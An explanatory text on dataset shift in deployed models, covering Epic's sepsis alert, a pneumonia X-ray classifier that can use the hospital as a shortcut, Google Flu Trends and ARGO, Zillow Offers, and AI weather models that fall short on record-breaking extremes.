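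Michigan Medicine switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the episode as an example of dataset shift.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains some of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but sending healthier patients home cannot increase the number of alerts. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from existing patients who got worse. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Many may have been right in the sense that the patients were in danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts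 around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. A hospital can use alert counts to detect a change in the model's inputs, but it needs patient outcomes to find out whether the model's errors have changed too.

### Version 2 and local retraining

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It also replaced the billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Dutta and colleagues list medications and procedures among the new version's inputs, so it still receives some information about what clinicians do.

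The other main change was local retraining, in which a hospital refits the model to its own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the model's structure, list of inputs and training settings. The hospitals matched each input to the corresponding field in their records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. They then ran it silently for almost six months in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. A silent run is a good way to test the model on the hospital's own recent patients, which is called local validation, because nobody can change a patient's treatment in response to the score.

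The second version performed clearly better. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in which the second version reached an AUC of 0.90 in an emergency department, against 0.77 for the first. In the 2026 study of four health systems, which covered 227,091 encounters, Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version, which beat the first at every site. It also largely passed Kamran and colleagues' test, since its AUC fell by at most 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop in most of their comparisons, but the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

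These tests leave out some difficult patients. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians eventually ordered a culture and antibiotics, so neither study can show whether the alarm flags patients whom clinicians miss altogether. Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since Epic considers the early scores unreliable without one. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan.

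False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer. This seems a stronger argument for local validation than the differences in AUC, because every hospital that uses the alarm has to choose a threshold.

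It is harder to tell how much local retraining contributed, because all four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without retraining at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the retrained models. The patients differed between the studies, so retraining may still help, but showing this would require testing both versions on the same patients.

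Tuttle and colleagues also question the usual way of calculating the AUC in their preprint. Like many researchers, they first used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. When the team instead tested at each hour whether the recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. Wong and colleagues got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 from a different calculation on individual predictions, so the size of the drop depends on the method. The hourly figures are probably closer to what a nurse experiences when responding to alerts through a shift.

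As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first, according to Wong and colleagues.

### How an X-ray classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut

A clinician's order for a blood culture is a shortcut in a sepsis model because it predicts sepsis well in past records but poorly at the moment when a warning would help. Shortcuts in image classifiers can be harder to notice because nobody lists the features these models use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018) that a pneumonia classifier could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

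In an invented training set, 1,000 X-rays come from hospital A, 30% of which show pneumonia, and 1,000 come from hospital B, 2% of which do. The hospitals use different machines, which leave slight differences in contrast or labelling on every X-ray. A classifier can lower its training loss by using these differences to identify the hospital, because an X-ray from A is 15 times as likely to show pneumonia as one from B.

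Now take a classifier that has learned only this. It ignores the lungs and gives every picture from A a high score and every picture from B a low one. Of the 320 pictures with pneumonia, 300 (94%) come from A. Of the 1,680 without, 980 (58%) come from B. To calculate the AUC, draw one picture from each group:

- The pneumonia picture comes from A and the healthy one from B with probability 0.94 × 0.58 ≈ 0.55. The classifier ranks them correctly.
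- Both come from the same hospital with probability 0.43. The scores are tied, which counts as half right and adds about 0.21.
- In the remaining 2% of draws the ranking is wrong.

The classifier has an AUC of about 0.76 even though it cannot detect pneumonia at all. A held-back test set from the same two hospitals would give the same figure. At a third hospital, the AUC would be 0.5 because the machines there leave the same traces on every picture.

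A real classifier would combine the traces with evidence from the lungs, so its performance would drop less, but the shortcut could still distort its probabilities. If the third hospital used the same machines as A but had as little pneumonia as B, the classifier would overestimate the risk for nearly every patient.

Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital exposes the problem, because the hospital's identity cannot help rank two patients from the same hospital. The classifier in the example would score 0.5 at both A and B. Pooling data from several hospitals created the shortcut here, even though it sounds like a remedy for mismatch. Developers could have avoided the shortcut by selecting X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common in both halves of the training set.

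### Deciding which inputs will stay reliable

Telling a shortcut from a sound feature takes some knowledge of how the data were produced. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, recommend drawing this knowledge as a diagram. Circles represent variables, and an arrow from one to another means changing the first would directly affect the second. A square represents the setting, such as the hospital or the year. An arrow from the square to a variable means the variable may behave differently in another setting, even if its other causes stay the same.

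In their lung cancer example, smoking raises the risk of cancer and cancer causes weight loss, so both could help a model predict the diagnosis. If a health service starts to screen more people, it will find some cancers earlier, before the patients have lost much weight. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss, but none to smoking. A model that relies on weight loss will need checking after the policy changes, while the effect of smoking on cancer should stay the same.

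In a diagram for the sepsis alarm, sepsis affects temperature and blood pressure, which make a clinician suspicious, and the suspicion leads to orders. Another arrow runs from the hospital to the orders, because each hospital has its own rules about when to test and treat. An order therefore reflects both the patient's condition and local practice, and its meaning can change when the model moves to another hospital. In the X-ray diagram, one arrow runs from the hospital to the frequency of pneumonia and another to the traces on the image. No arrow connects pneumonia with the traces, which are correlated in the pooled data only because both depend on the hospital. A developer who drew the diagram would know not to rely on that correlation at other hospitals.

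The diagram can also help identify the right repair. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. This looks like covariate shift, so researchers try importance weighting, with little success. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the readings. Differences in patients and equipment can look alike in the input data, so telling them apart requires finding out how each hospital takes its measurements.

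The method depends on what the developer knows about each setting. A developer who does not know that a hospital changed its monitors will leave out the arrow for that change, and the diagram will not show that it is missing. Butler and colleagues also say that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together, so there may be few inputs without an arrow from the setting. Removing the unstable inputs can reduce accuracy, and the remaining inputs may not predict well enough. Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, which used no clinicians' orders, did almost as well as Epic's on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it was barely better than chance on predictions made before treatment began.

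## Google Flu Trends and Zillow Offers

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, was a public service that estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from doctors and publishes the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. These figures appear one to two weeks late. Google could count searches within a day, so it hoped to give health officials an earlier warning.

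### Choosing 45 search terms from 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how the service worked. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and tested each one alone with the model

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q)

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used the term, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). They had 128 weeks of official figures for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. They fitted each model to three quarters of the weeks, measured its correlation with the official figures in the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every quarter had been held out once. Then they ranked the terms by average correlation and added up the searches for the best ones. The top 45 together gave the best fit to held-out weeks.

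All 45 terms were connected with flu, such as a symptom, a remedy or a complication. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to it. Some of these were about high school basketball, which Americans play during the flu season. The fit dropped steeply after the 81st term, "oscar nominations". The unrelated terms were left out because they ranked below the cutoff, not because anyone removed them by hand.

With 50 million candidate search terms, some will match the flu figures by chance. If each unrelated term had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching as well as a relevant one, about 500 would do so. Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against this by requiring a good fit in all nine regions. But the 1,152 data points cover only four winters and are far from independent, because flu rises and falls in much the same way across the country.

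Holding out some of the weeks protects against search terms that match the flu figures by chance, but not against terms that follow the season, because a search that becomes common every winter will also fit a held-out winter. The final model had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures for 42 later weeks, which again came mostly from a normal flu season. The CDC supplied no regional figures outside the season, so the training data had no summer weeks. Only an epidemic at an unusual time of year could show how far the model was detecting winter rather than flu.

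### The pandemic of 2009

Google Flu Trends' estimates were far too low when a new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that panic among healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up the weekly percentages of visits above the normal baseline. The total for the spring wave was 10.3 in the official figures and 0.3 in Google Flu Trends, so the model picked up about 3% of the excess illness.

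Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the service's correlation with official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave. They left out two weeks of intense media attention. Olson and colleagues, who defined the wave differently, report an R² of 0.91 for the same model. Correlation measures whether two curves move together and can be high even when one is much too low, so it was a poor main test for a service meant to estimate how much flu there was.

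Searches for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up 42% of the model's search volume, and in 2009 people made fewer of them than expected for the level of illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures. Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, suggest that the new virus's complications, the time of year and changes in how readily people saw a doctor may all have contributed.

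Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new version used about 160 terms, and searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, up from 8%. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but the training data included that wave. The second wave was a fairer test because most of it came after training. The correlation for that wave was 0.99, although Olson and colleagues found that the model captured only about three quarters of the excess illness that autumn.

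### Two years of overestimates

The new model then erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Olson and colleagues report that at the peak of the 2012–13 season it estimated flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the official figure was 6.1%.

Google Flu Trends was less accurate than a naive forecast that repeated the previous week's official figure. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) reported that its typical error was 3.0 times the naive forecast's in 2011–12 and 4.5 times in 2012–13. The comparison slightly favors the naive forecast, since official figures can take more than a week to appear, but even forecasts based on three-week-old figures estimated current flu levels better than Google's model did.

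There are three common explanations for why Google Flu Trends failed, and each fits different errors. Overfitting to seasonal patterns fits the errors of spring 2009, when flu arrived outside its usual months, but it does not explain why a model with mostly flu-related search terms overestimated flu in ordinary winters.

A change in what users searched for is consistent with the errors in both periods. In 2009 people searched less for flu complications, and in the winter of 2012–13 heavy news coverage probably led healthy people to look up flu. Yang and colleagues describe an unprecedented surge of searches at that season's peak. But news coverage in one winter can't explain why estimates had been too high since August 2011.

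Google had also changed its search product. In June 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up flu might click on a suggested search for flu treatments, which would raise the count of flu-related searches without any more illness. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, rose and fell with the model's errors. The timing makes this a plausible explanation for the long run of overestimates, but the evidence is indirect. Google never released the raw data, so outsiders could not rerun the model without the affected terms.

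Both kinds of change are concept drift, because the same volume of searches came to indicate a different amount of flu. The model could not adjust to either. It summed the searches for all its terms and multiplied the total by a fixed coefficient, so a term that became unreliable kept its full influence.

### Refitting the model every week

Yang and colleagues' alternative, ARGO, estimates a separate weight for every term and estimates all the weights again each week. This is rolling re-estimation. The model is

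yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ · yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ · Xᵢ,ₜ + error

where yₜ is the official flu figure for week t on the logit scale, yₜ₋ⱼ is the figure j weeks earlier, for each of the past 52 weeks, and Xᵢ,ₜ is the logarithm of the search volume for term i, for each of 100 terms. Every week the method fits μ and the α and β weights to the most recent 104 weeks only.

ARGO has to fit 152 weights to 104 data points, so it could also overfit. To reduce this risk, it adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. The penalty gives a term that adds little to the prediction a weight of exactly zero, and on average only 14 of the 100 search terms remained in a given week. The candidates for 2009 included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but the fit often gave such terms no weight.

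Yang and colleagues ran ARGO on past data, giving it official figures only up to the previous week. The table shows each method's root mean square error (a typical error that counts large misses more heavily) divided by that of the naive method, which repeats last week's figure. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the naive method.

| Season | Google Flu Trends | Last three official figures, refitted weekly | The same plus Google Flu Trends, refitted weekly | ARGO |
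|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

In the two bad seasons, adding Google's estimate to the official figures made the forecast worse, even with weekly refitting. Refitting could change the weight given to the combined estimate but could not separate its good search terms from its bad ones. ARGO could separate them, so the searches evidently still contained useful information in those seasons. ARGO also used a full year of official figures, which explains some of its lead.

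ARGO still makes mistakes when conditions change, but it recovers faster. It underestimated flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic, then shifted weight from past flu figures to searches the following week. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four. Yang and colleagues caution that another abrupt change in Google's search engine would affect ARGO too. Google discontinued Flu Trends in 2015.

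Weekly refitting depends on a steady supply of correct answers, and the CDC publishes one every week. When feedback is slower, a forecaster must keep using old weights for longer. A shorter training window allows faster adaptation but leaves less data for each fit.

### Removing the level and scale of a series

Some changes can be handled without refitting. Electricity use may grow by half while its daily pattern stays the same, and a neural network trained on the lower values may then forecast badly only because the new numbers are larger. Reversible instance normalisation, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes the recent level and scale of each series before the forecast and restores them afterwards:

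x̃ = (x − μₓ) / σₓ  forecast = σₓ · f(x̃) + μₓ

Here x is the window of recent values, μₓ and σₓ are its mean and standard deviation, and f is the network.

Suppose the training data contained the readings 90, 100, 110, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. In deployment the readings are 180, 200, 220, with mean 200 and standard deviation 20. Both windows normalize to −1, 0, 1. If the network has learned to continue this with 2, the forecasts are 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 and 200 + 2 × 20 = 240. The second forecast is sensible even though the training data contained no values near 200.

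In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of reversible instance normalisation matter by training the same network with different kinds of normalisation and evaluating it on new dates and new users. On electricity data, the network predicted the next day from a week of hourly readings. Its mean squared error was 23.55 with the usual normalisation, which uses one mean and standard deviation for all the training data, and 0.93 with reversible instance normalisation. Measuring the training loss on the normalised values, before restoring level and scale, reduced the error further to 0.59, perhaps because large and small users then count equally in training. The original method's two learned parameters, which rescale and shift the normalised values, made almost no difference.

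The method therefore handles changes in level and scale well, over time and between users. It did worse than the usual normalisation on road traffic data, where error rose from 6.51 to 7.30 in the same setting. The training and test data were already similar, and normalising each window made them less similar.

Normalisation also does not help with concept drift, which Berthelier and colleagues call conditional shift. It would not have fixed Google Flu Trends, where the relation between searches and illness had changed. Normalisation can even remove information the model needs. If the power line in the example can carry at most 220, the second series cannot rise to 240, but after normalisation the network cannot distinguish that series from the first.

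### Sellers accept the offers that are too high

In 2018, the American property website Zillow began buying homes from their owners to repair and resell. The service, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasts of resale prices. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032.

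Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". A month earlier, the company had paused new purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*.

A buyer like Zillow can lose money because prices are volatile, and also because owners choose which offers to accept. In a made-up example, a company values 300 homes that will each resell for $300,000. Its model values 100 of them at $280,000, 100 at $300,000 and 100 at $320,000, so it is right on average. Owners know roughly what their homes are worth, so the share who accept depends on the offer: 2% if it is $40,000 too low, 10% if it is $20,000 too low, 50% if it is correct, 90% if it is $20,000 too high and 98% if it is $40,000 too high.

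| The company offers | Homes bought | Average price paid | Average result per home, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 below its valuation | 62 | $295,500 | $4,500 gain |
| Its valuation | 150 | $310,700 | $10,700 loss |
| $20,000 above its valuation | 238 | $324,000 | $24,000 loss |

In the second row, the company buys 10 of the undervalued homes, 50 of the correctly valued ones and 90 of the overvalued ones. The model's average error in a test on all 300 homes would be zero, but the company would still lose money on the homes it bought. Here P covers the homes the model priced and Q covers the homes whose owners accepted, so the company's own offers create the mismatch. To buy more homes, the company has to raise its offers, which increases its average loss.

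This is a case of sample selection bias. An owner may know about a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour that is missing from the company's data, and owners who know of such problems are more likely to accept its offer. Among homes with identical records, the ones it buys are therefore worth less on average. Reweighting the training data by recorded features cannot correct for this. The company could measure the effect by comparing its errors on homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners turned it down and sold to someone else.

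Zillow's announcement does not mention this kind of selection, so its share of the losses can only be inferred. Selection alone would more likely cause a steady loss than a sudden one, but RealTrends (2021) quotes Barton as saying that Zillow's result per home swung by about 12 percentage points, from a profit in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Owners could choose whether to accept Zillow's offers in both quarters, but rising prices may have hidden the cost of selection until price growth slowed.

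Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers as well as its model. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their allegations. They say that in early 2021 the model underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow bought fewer homes than planned. They allege that managers then added an average of 4% to 8% to Zillow's offers between about June and August, under a programme called Project Ketchup. According to the investors, managers also cut renovation budgets, and contractors began to refuse work, which caused the backlog.

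The court had to take these claims as true when deciding whether the case could proceed, so they are not findings. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a trial is due in September 2027. The alleged increases are about as large as the loss per home that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter. If the investors are right, much of the overpayment may have come from the decision to bid above the model's prices, and a more accurate forecast would not have prevented that part.

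## AI weather models and events beyond the record

Google Flu Trends failed partly because the relation between searches and illness changed. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, but a weather model may receive inputs outside its training support, such as a storm stronger than any in its data. A model that had learned enough of the physics could still forecast that storm. Several research groups have tested whether current AI weather models can do so.

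Forecasting centres have long predicted the weather by solving the equations of physics on a computer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It produces a single detailed forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of 50 others that start from slightly different conditions and show how uncertain the outcome is. AI weather models are neural networks trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. A typical model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step with its own forecast as the input. These models are very accurate on average. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380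 measures of accuracy.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, by strength from Category 1 to Category 5. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on data without the stronger storms, then tested it on Category 5 storms. FourCastNet takes much less compute to train than newer models.

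The team measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. From ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 it made five training sets:

| Training set | Snapshots of the weather left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (roughly Category 3 to 5), or 25% of the data |
| Random | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
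| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in that ocean's tropics |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in that ocean's tropics |

The random set shows whether having less data alone makes a model worse. Sun and colleagues trained five models on each set from different random initial weights, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

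One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours in 2023. With the full or random training set, almost all forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong cyclones in training, every forecast had the storm weaken at first and then slowly strengthen again, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

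The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day, but then the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, the storm in the input was already stronger than any in training, and the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

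### Why the global score did not change

The usual global accuracy scores did not reveal this. The models trained on the full set, the random set and the set without strong cyclones had similar root mean square errors and similar anomaly correlation coefficients, which measure the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal weather. The three groups also did about equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms. The models that had never trained on strong cyclones even predicted the paths of Category 5 storms as well as the others did, probably because the large-scale winds that steer a storm are not rare.

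A global average hides the failure because cyclones cover so little of the globe. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, cite an estimate that they occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's typical error were 1 unit everywhere and then tripled at those points, the mean squared error would rise from 1 to 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 9 = 1.04, and the root mean square error would rise by only 2%. Category 5 storms cover much less than 0.5% of the globe, so tripling the error only in those storms would change the average even less. In Chalumeau and colleagues' tests, two AI models that differed by about 1% in a global score differed by 3% to 5% around cyclones.

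### Strong storms from another ocean

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude cyclones with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the models forecast a Category 5 storm. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, and their winds are strongest near the centre. Midlatitude cyclones get theirs from temperature contrasts, and their winds can be weak even where the pressure is very low. The training data therefore lacked a Category 5 storm's combination of pressure, wind and other variables, although it included pressures that low.

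Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms from one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, predicted that every tested storm there would strengthen. Many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from models trained on the full data set. Sun and colleagues found this transfer somewhat surprising because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms in the training data.

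The team also checked whether FourCastNet fails because it has not learned the physics of a cyclone. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the air circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

g · ∂Z/∂r = V² / r + f · V

where Z is the height of a given pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is the acceleration of gravity and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. Yet models with the full training set forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. The lack of similar storms in training is therefore a better explanation than the lack of balance.

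Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, a 2022 model, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to others. They expect other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way. In the 2024 preprint of *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they wrote that AI models "will fail" to accurately forecast extremes that are unprecedented worldwide, but they changed this to "might fail" in the published version. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which a network lost almost the entire effect of a warmer climate on a Californian storm within 24 hours. That network was of the same type as FourCastNet, so the failure adds little evidence about newer models.

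### Local records for heat, cold and wind

Few groups can afford to retrain a weather model 25 times. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested already trained models on real events beyond the historical record. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any more extreme value in the test year as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since a single heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells.

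Over all of 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and GraphCast and Fuxi also beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The AI models forecast too few records and made the extremes too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near each place's previous record. HRES's errors grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records.

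Testing only on record-breaking days can mislead, because a model that forecast a record every day would never miss one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on the cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. It also had the better trade-off between missed records and false alarms.

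### Forecasting an average

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, dispute what the comparison with HRES shows. The AI models in that comparison give one value for each place and time, and such models usually learn by minimising squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst of them.

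Suppose there is a 20% chance that tomorrow's temperature will reach 42 °C and an 80% chance that it will reach 36 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C. The mean is 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.2 °C. The expected squared errors of three possible forecasts are

- for 37.2 °C, 0.2 × 4.8² + 0.8 × 1.2² = 5.76
- for 36 °C, 0.2 × 6² = 7.2
- for 42 °C, 0.8 × 6² = 28.8

A model trained on squared error should therefore forecast 37.2 °C, a temperature that will not occur. About 20 of 100 such days would break the record, but the model would not forecast a record on any of them, even if it had learned the odds perfectly.

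Uncertainty about location has a similar effect. If a peak in wind speed, 20 m/s above its surroundings, is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring grid cells, a forecast that puts the whole peak in one cell has no error half the time. Otherwise it is wrong in both cells, which meteorologists call the double penalty, and its total squared error is 20² + 20² = 800. The average is therefore 400. A forecast of 10 m/s above the surroundings in both cells always has a total of 10² + 10² = 200, so a model scores better by halving the peak.

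Averaging explains why an AI model forecasts too few records, but it does not seem to explain why HRES had smaller errors on the days when records fell. Suppose HRES had no more information than the AI model and forecast either 36 °C or 42 °C at random, with the right odds. On the days that reached 42 °C, it would have forecast 36 °C four times out of five, for a root mean square error of √(0.8 × 6²) ≈ 5.4 °C, compared with 4.8 °C for the mean forecast. HRES therefore probably had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble average for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random pick would do so about half the time. Its advantage over the AI models was also largest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least.

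### Comparing whole ensembles

Wessel and colleagues' second argument is stronger. They avoided the problem of averages by comparing the IFS ensemble with AI models that also produce ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. One of these, WeatherNext2, was trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a forecast distribution and an outcome y is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

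where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, E is the average over such draws, and lower is better. The first term rewards forecasts close to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In the temperature example, an ensemble with 20% of its members at 42 °C and 80% at 36 °C has an expected score of 0.96. With all members at 37.2 °C the score would be 1.92, and with all of them at 36 °C it would be 1.2. This loss therefore rewards a model for keeping the less likely extreme in its forecast.

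The other AI model, WeatherGen, is an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. Wessel and colleagues also adjusted the IFS ensemble statistically, as weather services often do, by correcting its average and spread from its errors in 2018 and 2019. The results for heat records were:

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Observed records per forecast record, three days ahead | Improvement in Brier score over the unadjusted IFS, three days ahead |
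|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, unadjusted | 39–45% | 1.48 | |
| IFS, adjusted | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it did not. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every IFS ensemble member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to values near the observed temperature.

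The unadjusted IFS looks very poor in the first column, but a simple correction removed most of its misses. That correction also made the IFS forecast too many records, which is why its Brier score improved less than those of the AI models. WeatherNext2 missed few records without forecasting too many, so its advantage on this measure is real.

The result depends on the reference data. ERA5 and the analyses from which HRES starts its forecasts are both estimates of the actual weather, but they often differ on where records occurred in 2022. ERA5 has 622,799 heat records and the HRES analyses have 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. The table uses the HRES analyses, which developers had used to fine-tune both AI models. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and the IFS was better at predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur.

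The AI models also outperformed the IFS against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS. These percentages may be high partly because a station measures one spot, while a forecast describes a grid cell about 25 km wide. Still, missing half the records is a concern for anyone who wants to know how hot a particular town will get.

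### Better paths but weak winds

Heat is a favourable case because temperature varies smoothly from place to place. Chalumeau and colleagues tested some of the same models on tropical cyclones. They turned the cyclone positions in each ensemble into a probability map and checked how much probability lay near the storm's actual path. On 41 storms in 2025, FGN (the research name for WeatherNext2) did better than the IFS ensemble about 90% of the time. GenCast's operational version did so for 78% of storms.

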